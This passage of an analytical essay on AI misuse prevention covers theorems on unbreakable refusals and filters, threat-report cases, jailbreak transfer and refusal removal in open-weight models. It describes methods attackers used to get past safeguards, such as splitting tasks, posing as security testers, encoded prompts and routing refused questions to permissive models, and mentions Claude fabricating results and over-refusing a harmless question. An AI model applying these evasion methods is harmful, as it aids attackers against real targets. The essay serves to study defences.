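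Real questions are not independent, so the true figures would be less dramatic. The calculation still explains why OpenAI watches a wider span of activity on accounts it considers risky. It also explains why no single company can fully solve the problem, since none of them sees the whole pattern if the questions go to several companies' models. Splitting also requires the criminal to know what parts the project needs and how to fit them together, so it suits people with some expertise better than novices.

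### Wolf's theorem: a long enough prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, even much better training can't make a model's refusals unbreakable. If a model keeps any probability of behaving in some undesirable way, and that behaviour is sufficiently distinguishable from the rest of its behaviour, some long enough prompt will bring it out.

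They treat the model as a mixture of two text-writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is the bad component, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. Good training makes α very small. The theorem then needs three things to be true:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad component goes on behaving badly whatever the prompt.
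- Text written by the bad component stays distinguishable from the good component's text. On average, each new sentence must favour the bad component by at least a fixed amount, β, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

A prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, a sentence that is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one multiplies the odds on the bad component by ten. If the bad component's initial weight, α, is one in a million, the odds are even after six such sentences. After eight they are 100 to 1, and the model behaves almost exactly like its bad component.

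| Starting weight of the bad component (α) | How much likelier each sentence is under the bad component | Sentences to reach even odds | Sentences to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 times | 20 | 27 |
| 1 in a million | 10 times | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 times | 9 | 11 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 times | 5 | 6 |

The theorem gives a guaranteed length of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences, where ε is how far the model's average behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1, may be from the bad component's worst guaranteed level. With α at one in a million, a tenfold ratio (β of about 2.3) and ε at 0.01, the formula gives about nine sentences, close to the eight in the table.

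Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only three sentences to the required adversarial prompt at the tenfold ratio. Other precautions also have limited effect. Generating 1,000 answers and always picking the best-behaved one adds about three sentences too. Safety instructions at the start of the conversation lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length. The model's refusals during a conversation help in the same way, because they count as evidence for the good component.

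#### When sharper separation shortens the prompt

The length also depends on β, so training that makes bad behaviour rarer can still shorten the prompt an attacker needs. This can happen if training also makes bad behaviour more distinct from good behaviour, because each adversarial sentence then has more influence. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the weight of the bad component falls from one in a million to one in a billion, but the ratio rises from 10 to 100, so the prompt needed to reach 99 percent shrinks from eight sentences to six. If the ratio had stayed at 10, the prompt would have grown to eleven sentences. Whether training makes a model easier or harder to push into bad behaviour depends on whether the change in distinctness or the change in rarity has the larger effect.

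Wolf and colleagues found a hint that ordinary training has both effects. They estimated that β was about five times as large in a Llama 2 chat model as in its base model. They left it as an open conjecture that reinforcement learning makes undesirable behaviour easier to reach. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, later used this conjecture in a broader argument that better-aligned models may be easier to misalign.

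#### How realistic the assumptions are

The mixture is easy to accept, because anyone can divide a model's output into better and worse parts. α also plausibly stays above zero, since all four small models that Kapoor and colleagues tested still gave harmful openings some probability when refusing. When the researchers applied known jailbreaks and sampled repeatedly, three of the models answered each of the 100 requests harmfully at least once.

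The other two assumptions are stronger. They idealise the model by supposing that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt and that the difference between the components never fades as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2's chat model that they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in. Text from this copy made the original model behave badly within a few sentences, at about the rate the theory predicts.

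The experiments concerned attitudes, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration. The next sentence will show that a model has become disagreeable, but useful help with a cyberattack requires a long and accurate answer. The theorem applies to behaviour scored one sentence at a time and doesn't address accuracy, so it could hold for a model whose bad component tries to help criminals but gets everything wrong.

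### Why no efficient filter catches every harmful prompt

Wolf's theorem covers a model alone, without a filter in front of it to block dangerous prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

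The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows which two prime numbers multiply to give n, and can use them to calculate the answer quickly.

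In the proof, the harmful request is locked in such a puzzle, and the puzzle is hidden in what looks like ordinary text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. This is an extreme version of the point about safety-capability parity, since a filter that is weaker than the model will miss whatever only the model can work out.

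The result mainly assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the filter is substantially weaker than the model. Developers want cheap filters because running a second model of equal power on every request would be expensive. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result for much stronger filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

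Even the main version of the proof relies on an odd model, one built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey their contents. The researchers concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. That is a fair warning, but the proof only shows that some model can defeat every fast filter, which could be true even if Claude and Gemini can't.

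A filter on the finished answer has more information to work with, but Ball and colleagues show that it can fail too, even when it has more computing time than the model. Their result assumes that the harm is itself hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. The result is much less worrying for plain instructions for making a weapon, where the harm is visible in the text.

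Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have no access to a model's internal workings. This is a reason not to rely on outside filters alone, but it doesn't rule out the classifiers that OpenAI uses to examine activity inside the network, or training that improves the model's own judgement.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are existence results. Wolf's proves that a prompt exists but doesn't establish how much work finding it takes. The proof draws the prompt from the bad component, which an outsider can't access directly, and a substitute that works for a small open-weight model may not work for a commercial one. A product could meet every condition of the theorem and still take an attacker months of skilled work to break.

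Wolf's theorem also doesn't cover detection, where the mathematics partly favours the defender. The prompts in the proof work because they are far more likely to come from the bad component than from the good one. A monitor that could estimate this difference reasonably well could use it to detect them. If a larger difference makes a model easier to manipulate, it should also make the attack easier to detect. For example, if each sentence is 10 times as likely under the bad component, a prompt of eight sentences is 100 million times as likely.

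Ball's prompts escape that kind of detection, but only when the model has the unusual ability to unlock them. Neither theorem establishes that an ordinary model has prompts that are short, take little compute to find and evade every practical filter. The theorems also leave out account bans, identity checks and limits on how often someone can try, which can stop an attacker who has not yet found a prompt that works.

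## How a broken safeguard leads to harm

A broken safeguard leads to harm only if someone uses the model against a real target, the model's answers are good enough to help, and the plan works. A prompt that defeats every safeguard in a test therefore doesn't harm anyone by itself. Even when an attack succeeds, the attacker might have done just as well without the model.

Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available. If a gang robs 20 companies a year without a chatbot and 50 a year once it starts using one, the chatbot has added 30 robberies. If the gang uses the chatbot only to tidy up ransom notes and still robs 20 companies, the misuse is real but the chatbot has added almost nothing. In real cases, nobody can observe how many robberies the gang would have committed without the chatbot, so estimates of uplift rely on judgement rather than measurement.

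Most of the evidence on real misuse comes from the developers' own threat reports. A developer can see what a user typed, but often can't see what the user did with the answer.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the group had built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system divided each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

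The group got past Claude's safety training by hiding the purpose of the work. Monitoring caught the group because the activity went on for so long, but only after the attacks had begun. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Claude mostly contributed labour, and Anthropic estimates that it did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The software tools were mostly standard and free. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

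The well-funded state group using Claude targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The safeguard failed and the harm was real, but it is harder to judge how much Claude helped. The group could surely have broken into a few organisations without Claude, which probably let it attack many at once with few people.

Most attackers used Claude less ambitiously. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 percent had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network (lateral movement). The espionage group used 30 of the hacking techniques in a standard catalogue, fewer than some low-risk accounts. The group stood out because its system linked the techniques into a nearly automatic attack.

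The researchers rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, because it adds together the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Someone who writes working malware and never uses it can still score highly.

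### Thieves, activists and rocket builders

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not typical. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

Several hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data and demand payment. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, the attackers started with one stolen login token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

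Some of these attackers had also stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. An attack that uses a stolen key looks like the customer's own activity, and the customer gets the bill. In a month-long campaign using stolen keys, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. The activist then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement.

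The stolen keys got these attackers past the access rules and made bans less useful, but they don't explain why Claude did the work. Claude may have missed the purpose of the requests, or a jailbreak may have overcome its refusals. The attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. The uplift came from speed and volume, and it was probably large in the activist's case, since one person did what would once have taken a team.

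A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the project. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a usable weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

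In another case, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, in order to get European goods to Russian customers despite trade controls. Anthropic says such cases are hard to catch because each request looks ordinary.

### Biology research that classifiers did and did not stop

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. All the users were working around its ban on access from certain countries. The classifiers responded very differently:

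| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the whole grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help with data and study design |
| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
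| A catalogue of venom toxins | Mostly allowed it, by design | Help building the catalogue and software to optimise the toxins |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Mostly allowed it, by design | Help with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so these may not be cases of misuse. The same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. The classifiers mostly did not flag the toxin projects because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot determine a researcher's intentions from such technical work, and that the most advanced biology abilities are safe to offer only to approved users.

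The bird flu case is the best evidence here that a safeguard can reduce uplift without stopping the user. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. Anthropic judged that a stronger model would have helped much more. The company's tests suggest that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon.

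Safeguards can also be missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. An attacker on those platforms would not have needed to jailbreak a classifier. Without logs, it would be hard to establish afterwards whether anyone had exploited the gap.

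### Propaganda, fraud and violence

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

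The refusal worked, but it didn't prevent the campaign. The campaign had little effect because hardly anyone saw it. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views when OpenAI checked. According to the user, social media companies removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

Finding an audience seems to be harder than producing propaganda. A French advertising firm used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic found little sign that real people read most of them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that got ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices, though it refused the same users' requests for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The posted comments got almost no response. In cases like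 these, a model can greatly increase an operation's output while adding very little harm.

Fraud is different, because one convincing conversation can be enough to take someone's money. OpenAI banned a group, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The group used an AI chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist and ChatGPT to translate and write messages pressing victims to pay. OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it could not confirm the scammers' own figures. Translation and flirting are ordinary uses of a chatbot, so safeguards would have little basis for blocking many of these requests. How much AI helped is uncertain because romance scams existed long before it, but automatic translation and conversation probably let the group handle more victims.

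People have also used chatbots to prepare violence. Timm and colleagues write that lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used them in combat and daily operations. An attacker may not need a jailbreak, because they might ask only for information a model would provide to anyone, such as a building's opening hours or the layout of a city centre. Whether the model made the attack more likely or more deadly depends on what information it provided and how easily the attacker could have found it elsewhere.

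### How much ability a jailbreak costs

Some jailbreaks make a model answer but also make the answers worse. A prompt written in code, for example, forces the model to decode the question as well as solve it. Researchers call this loss of performance a jailbreak tax. If the tax were high, a broken safeguard would matter less, because the attacker would get poor answers.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much capability Claude models lose when jailbroken, known as the jailbreak tax. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, ran 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice biology tests. They tried ten phrasings of each question and kept the best result, since a real attacker would also look for the one that worked best.

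Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its score when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 percent when it reasoned for as long as possible. At those rates, a Haiku score of 60 percent would fall to about 40, and an Opus score of 90 percent would fall to about 83. On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Someone choosing between those two would learn more from Opus, despite its loss in performance.

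The gap arises largely because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, which stronger models are better at reading. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku could not. Wei and colleagues found that this skill makes stronger models more vulnerable to disguised requests. It also helps them give better answers to those requests.

Most of the jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so they are of little use to an attacker even if they barely reduce the model's performance. The exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that AISI announced in February. It puts machine-generated text before the question without changing the question. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. It reduced Opus 4.6's test scores by only 2 percent.

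The researchers used harmless questions and assumed the results would carry over to harmful ones. Multiple-choice tests may also understate the tax, because a model that can't read a four-option question can still guess correctly a quarter of the time.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 an agentic task, and jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average. A small loss at each step could produce a large loss overall. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time completes the whole task about 60 percent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model completes the task only about 35 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that errors build up this way but have not tested it.

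They recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. The evidence supports that advice for question answering. In a long cyberattack, the loss of capability from a jailbreak may still offer some protection, though the espionage group avoided that loss altogether by lying to Claude in plain language.

### The attacker's choice of model

An attacker who gets a refusal can try another company's model. The cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold in FAR.AI's tests, so switching can make an attack much cheaper. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described criminals and propagandists who used several models for different parts of their work.

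The people behind the chikungunya case ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Their software automatically sent questions to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them, and they wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the project as a way of dealing with excessive refusals.

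A safeguard on one model prevents only the uplift that an attacker can't get from the next best option. Suppose a strong model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 10 to 40 percent, and a poorly protected rival model would raise it to 30 percent. Perfect safeguards on the strong model would lower the attacker's chance by only 10 points. If the rival could raise it only to 12 percent, the same safeguards would lower it by 28 points.

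The rival model may be an open-weight one running on the attacker's own computers. The Chinese operation against Takaichi was part of a wider programme that used locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

#### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

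The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has only a few such networks, and a model may stall on them because it plans poorly or because it lacks hacking skill.

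Open models can also be much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

If the lag stays the same, safeguards on a new closed model keep its hacking abilities away from determined criminals for four to seven months at most. Defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws. But the lag could grow again. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI said its results did not predict whether open models would match them. The estimate covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

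#### Keeping refusals in an open model

Refusals barely slowed AISI's testers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI had already jailbroken easily, occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers just asked again a few times. Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it until it stops refusing. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse this way, and Guo and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless examples can reverse it.

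A sturdier approach would be to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, so that retraining can't bring out a hidden ability. This seems more promising for biological weapons, where some of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. An attacker could also try to teach the model the missing material, though that takes more data and expertise than removing a refusal. AISI thinks that combining measures in training, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

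### What bans and refusals still achieve

Criminals go to a lot of trouble to get closed models, which they would not do if open models were a perfect substitute. A Russian-speaking gang that used to rob hotel booking sites attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed. Other criminals sell access to Claude through stolen keys, and one group sold fake access, secretly passing its customers' questions to a different model. Even the Chinese propagandists who campaigned against American data centres used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not tell why they preferred it to a Chinese model.

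Attackers who use a closed model risk detection. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. An AI company can sometimes catch an operation while its organisers are still preparing it, before a social media company would have anything to see. Anthropic shut down the account behind the 70 fake news sites before they had built a real audience.

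Bans work less well against people who are organised and expect them. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya research in May 2026, its operator was back within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

A refusal can also make a plan less harmful without ending it. A propagandist working for Russian interests in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but Claude had not helped single out those people for arrest or worse.

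Some attackers presumably give up after a refusal. Most people who entered Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest never broke a model, and an impulsive or unskilled criminal may not try for as long as they did. Threat reports can't show how common this is, because someone who gets a refusal and closes the window leaves no operation to investigate. The reports also leave out attackers developers never caught, so nobody can use them to work out what share of would-be attackers safeguards stop.

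## What repeated failure shows about how hard prevention is

Many people take the history of broken safeguards as proof that misuse is very hard to prevent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI developers have strong reasons to prevent misuse and have made serious attempts.
2. Testers broke the safeguards of every developer they examined.
3. The best explanation is that prevention is intrinsically hard, so that even a capable and well-funded company would struggle.

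Repeated failure is weaker evidence that prevention is difficult if something else explains the failures equally well. Some developers may have failed because they did not try very hard, or several may have failed for a shared reason that a different approach would avoid.

### How hard developers have tried

Anthropic had obvious reasons to try to prevent misuse, and in the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Even so, one narrow bypass kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

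State laws add some pressure. According to WIRED, California and New York require leading developers to publish safety reports, and Illinois will soon require outside audits. But the federal government had passed no specific safety requirements by July 2026, and a company could presumably meet a reporting requirement by honestly describing weak safeguards.

Other developers seem to have tried less. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, gave an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard. When FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak, one developer replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap". Another developer, when shown the same kind of output, treated it as a top-priority emergency.

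Effort also varies within a company. FAR.AI found Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 much harder to break for biological weapons than for chemical weapons or explosives, so Google and xAI evidently knew how to strengthen a model but had not done so in all three areas. Gleave explained that voluntary commitments had concentrated on biology and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for a product. Chemistry is also harder to safeguard, because international treaties already list the chemical weapons themselves and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

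FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. Some of the successful jailbreaks were built from parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI has since proposed these defences as a minimum standard for the industry.

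Xander Davies of AISI also credits effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he recalled that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse, but he said he had seen little sign of this. He was more pessimistic than FAR.AI about the future and thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

The two views are compatible because they concern different attackers. FAR.AI assembled its attacks from known techniques, which a developer can choose to block. Davies's team invents new techniques when the old ones stop working. A developer can't design a defense specifically for a technique nobody has thought of yet, but it can make finding one slow and expensive.

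Differences in effort matter because a failure by a company that barely tried is poor evidence that prevention is hard. Suppose testers would break a careless developer's product 95 percent of the time if prevention is hard and 90 percent of the time if it is manageable. A break then barely changes the odds between the two. If the figures for a careful developer are 95 and 30 percent, a break roughly triples the odds that prevention is hard rather than manageable. The most informative failures are therefore those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products held up best.

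Even a careful developer has reasons to limit its safeguards. Gleave pointed out that Anthropic can keep a wide safety margin in biology, where it mostly annoys people with harmless questions. (Fable 5 sent Gleave to a weaker model for asking how sake is fermented.) The same approach would be ruinous in programming, because writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is much like writing ordinary system software, and coding tools bring in much of the revenue. Any company that wants its model to be useful will face the same conflict, so limiting safeguards for this reason is part of the difficulty of prevention rather than a sign of neglect.

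### Minutes, hours or weeks

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's leaderboard attacks, but in August 2026 Gleave and co-authors reported that testers had used a universal jailbreak to make it help with cyberattacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested the Claude models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and found that most automated attacks failed but some succeeded.

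So the second premise is close to true if "broke" means "broke at least once", but that condition is very easy to meet. In Gray Swan's November contest, the 26 models received an average of about 220,000 messages each. A product that failed only once in 100,000 tries would still have had nearly a 90 percent chance of failing at least once in the contest. Almost any product will fail with enough testing, so a single failure is weak evidence of how well it would resist a criminal.

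The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative than the fact that they can be broken. Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best products of OpenAI or Anthropic, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. Together with the hundredfold spread in costs on the leaderboard, this suggests that developers can make safeguards much harder to break, but not unbreakable.

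Some alleged failures also don't fit the argument well. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that the security leaders who opposed the government's order over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 argued that the same issue existed in other leading models. If they are right, one could count the bypass as a failure by every major developer, but it would mostly show that the same answer can help both defenders and attackers.

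### Whether several failures are several pieces of evidence

Suppose testers break the products of four careful developers, and one such failure on its own would triple the odds that prevention is hard. If the failures are independent, together they multiply the odds by 81. If all four products share one weakness, the three failures after the first add almost nothing.

The developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods to teach refusal and read the same research. The same few teams, including AISI, FAR.AI and Gray Swan, test many of their products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses evidence that models built from the same components tend to give correlated outputs.

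A shared weakness might still be unavoidable. If burglars open ten banks that all bought the same lock, the break-ins show that the lock is weak, but not whether anyone can make a better one. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, accepts that no model will be perfectly resistant but proposes a different design, in which several independent programs would examine each output and any one of them could flag it as dangerous. No program could clear an output simply by finding nothing wrong, and the system would treat whatever it could not analyse as a risk. The failures of today's products don't show how well such a system would work, though it would probably refuse many harmless requests.

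#### Attacks that carry over

If models share weaknesses, an attack designed for one should often work on another. Researchers have found many examples of this, which they call transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that an automated system wrote for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt also worked on a model from a different family with only about 125 million parameters. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, described jailbreaks that his team found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems.

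Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar each pair of models was, they recorded each model's internal activity on 10,000 harmless prompts and noted which prompts produced similar activity. Two models counted as similar if they grouped the prompts in the same way.

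When two models were very similar, the attacks that worked best on one were reliably the ones that broke the other. Less similar pairs gave mixed results. The researchers then made some pairs more similar by training one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks designed for the imitator became more effective against the original. An attacker could try the same thing with a commercial model, since any customer can get its ordinary answers.

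Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a basic flaw in how models represent text, as well as gaps in their safety training. If so, a company could write its own excellent safety training examples and its models could still share the flaw with those of its rivals. That would support the view that prevention is intrinsically hard, at least for models of this type. But they did not identify the flaw, and the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters and no external safeguards.

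Attacks that work on one model do not always transfer to others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that feed chosen numbers directly into a network in place of words. These attacks did not transfer among eight language models, even between models whose internal layers were the same width. Models seem to interpret language in similar ways, but the internal codes they use to represent it seem much less similar. This limit gives developers little protection, because ordinary customers can send only text.

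Commercial products may also share fewer weaknesses than they used to. According to Gleave, attacks developed by inspecting an open model's internals now transfer less well to closed models, because companies' training methods have diverged. The tricks that still work widely are more like those used to con a gullible person, such as claiming to be a licensed expert or saying that refusals are offensive in one's culture.

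#### Models that differ only by chance

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much models trained the same way overlap in the jailbreaks that work on them. They used three base models for each of 25 recipes for assembling training text. The three differed only in the random numbers that set the network's starting weights and the order of the text. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, which produced 150 models of about a billion parameters each.

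Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then calculated the correlation between these rates for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pair matched perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
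|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same recipe, but different base models | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten.

Chance made a surprisingly large difference. Training a new base model from the same recipe lowered the correlation far more than switching to another recipe did. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best 67 percent of the time after new safety training, but only 27 percent of the time after a new base training run. Even when the researchers repeated a run with the same random numbers, the correlation rose only to 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations were enough to change the resulting model.

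The bottom row of the table matters most for judging whether the models failed independently. Models that shared neither a base model nor a recipe were still far from independent in their failures, with a correlation of 0.779. Knowing which prompts broke one of them would account for about 60 percent of the variation between prompts in the other.

Much of this agreement arises because some attacks are strong against every model. On 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers subtracted the general strength of each attack template and the general difficulty of refusing each request. The gap in agreement between pairs with the same base model and pairs with only the same recipe then widened from 0.210 to 0.525. The same attacks were generally strong against separately trained models, but the particular combinations of attack and request that succeeded overlapped much less.

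*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. A reader who expects no agreement will find 0.779 shocking, while one who expects strong attacks to work on every model will find the remaining overlap modest.

Commercial products probably overlap less than these small models did. All 150 models had the same safety training, whereas companies design their own and add their own classifiers. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a second set of safety examples and found a similar gap, but they did not compare models trained on different sets. Their automated judge also missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the estimated average rate of non-refusal from 53 percent to about 28 percent.

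Failures at several developers therefore count as more than one piece of evidence, but as fewer pieces than there are developers. The study also gives developers a reason not to reuse old test results after training a new base model. The jailbreaks that worked on the previous model are an unreliable guide to which ones will work on the new model, even if nothing else has changed.

### What "hard to prevent" could mean

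People who say that misuse is hard to prevent may mean that perfect prevention is impossible, that good prevention takes a lot of resources, that safety training is not enough by itself, or that even layered safeguards cannot deter most attackers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

On June 12, Anthropic wrote that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider". By the end of the month, it was calling full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, without limiting the claim to the present. The record of past failures strongly supports the first claim but can't establish the second, and the mathematical results that point toward the second depend on demanding assumptions. Anthropic also benefits if people believe that nobody could have done better, though it said much the same when it launched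 Fable 5, before it had a failure to explain.

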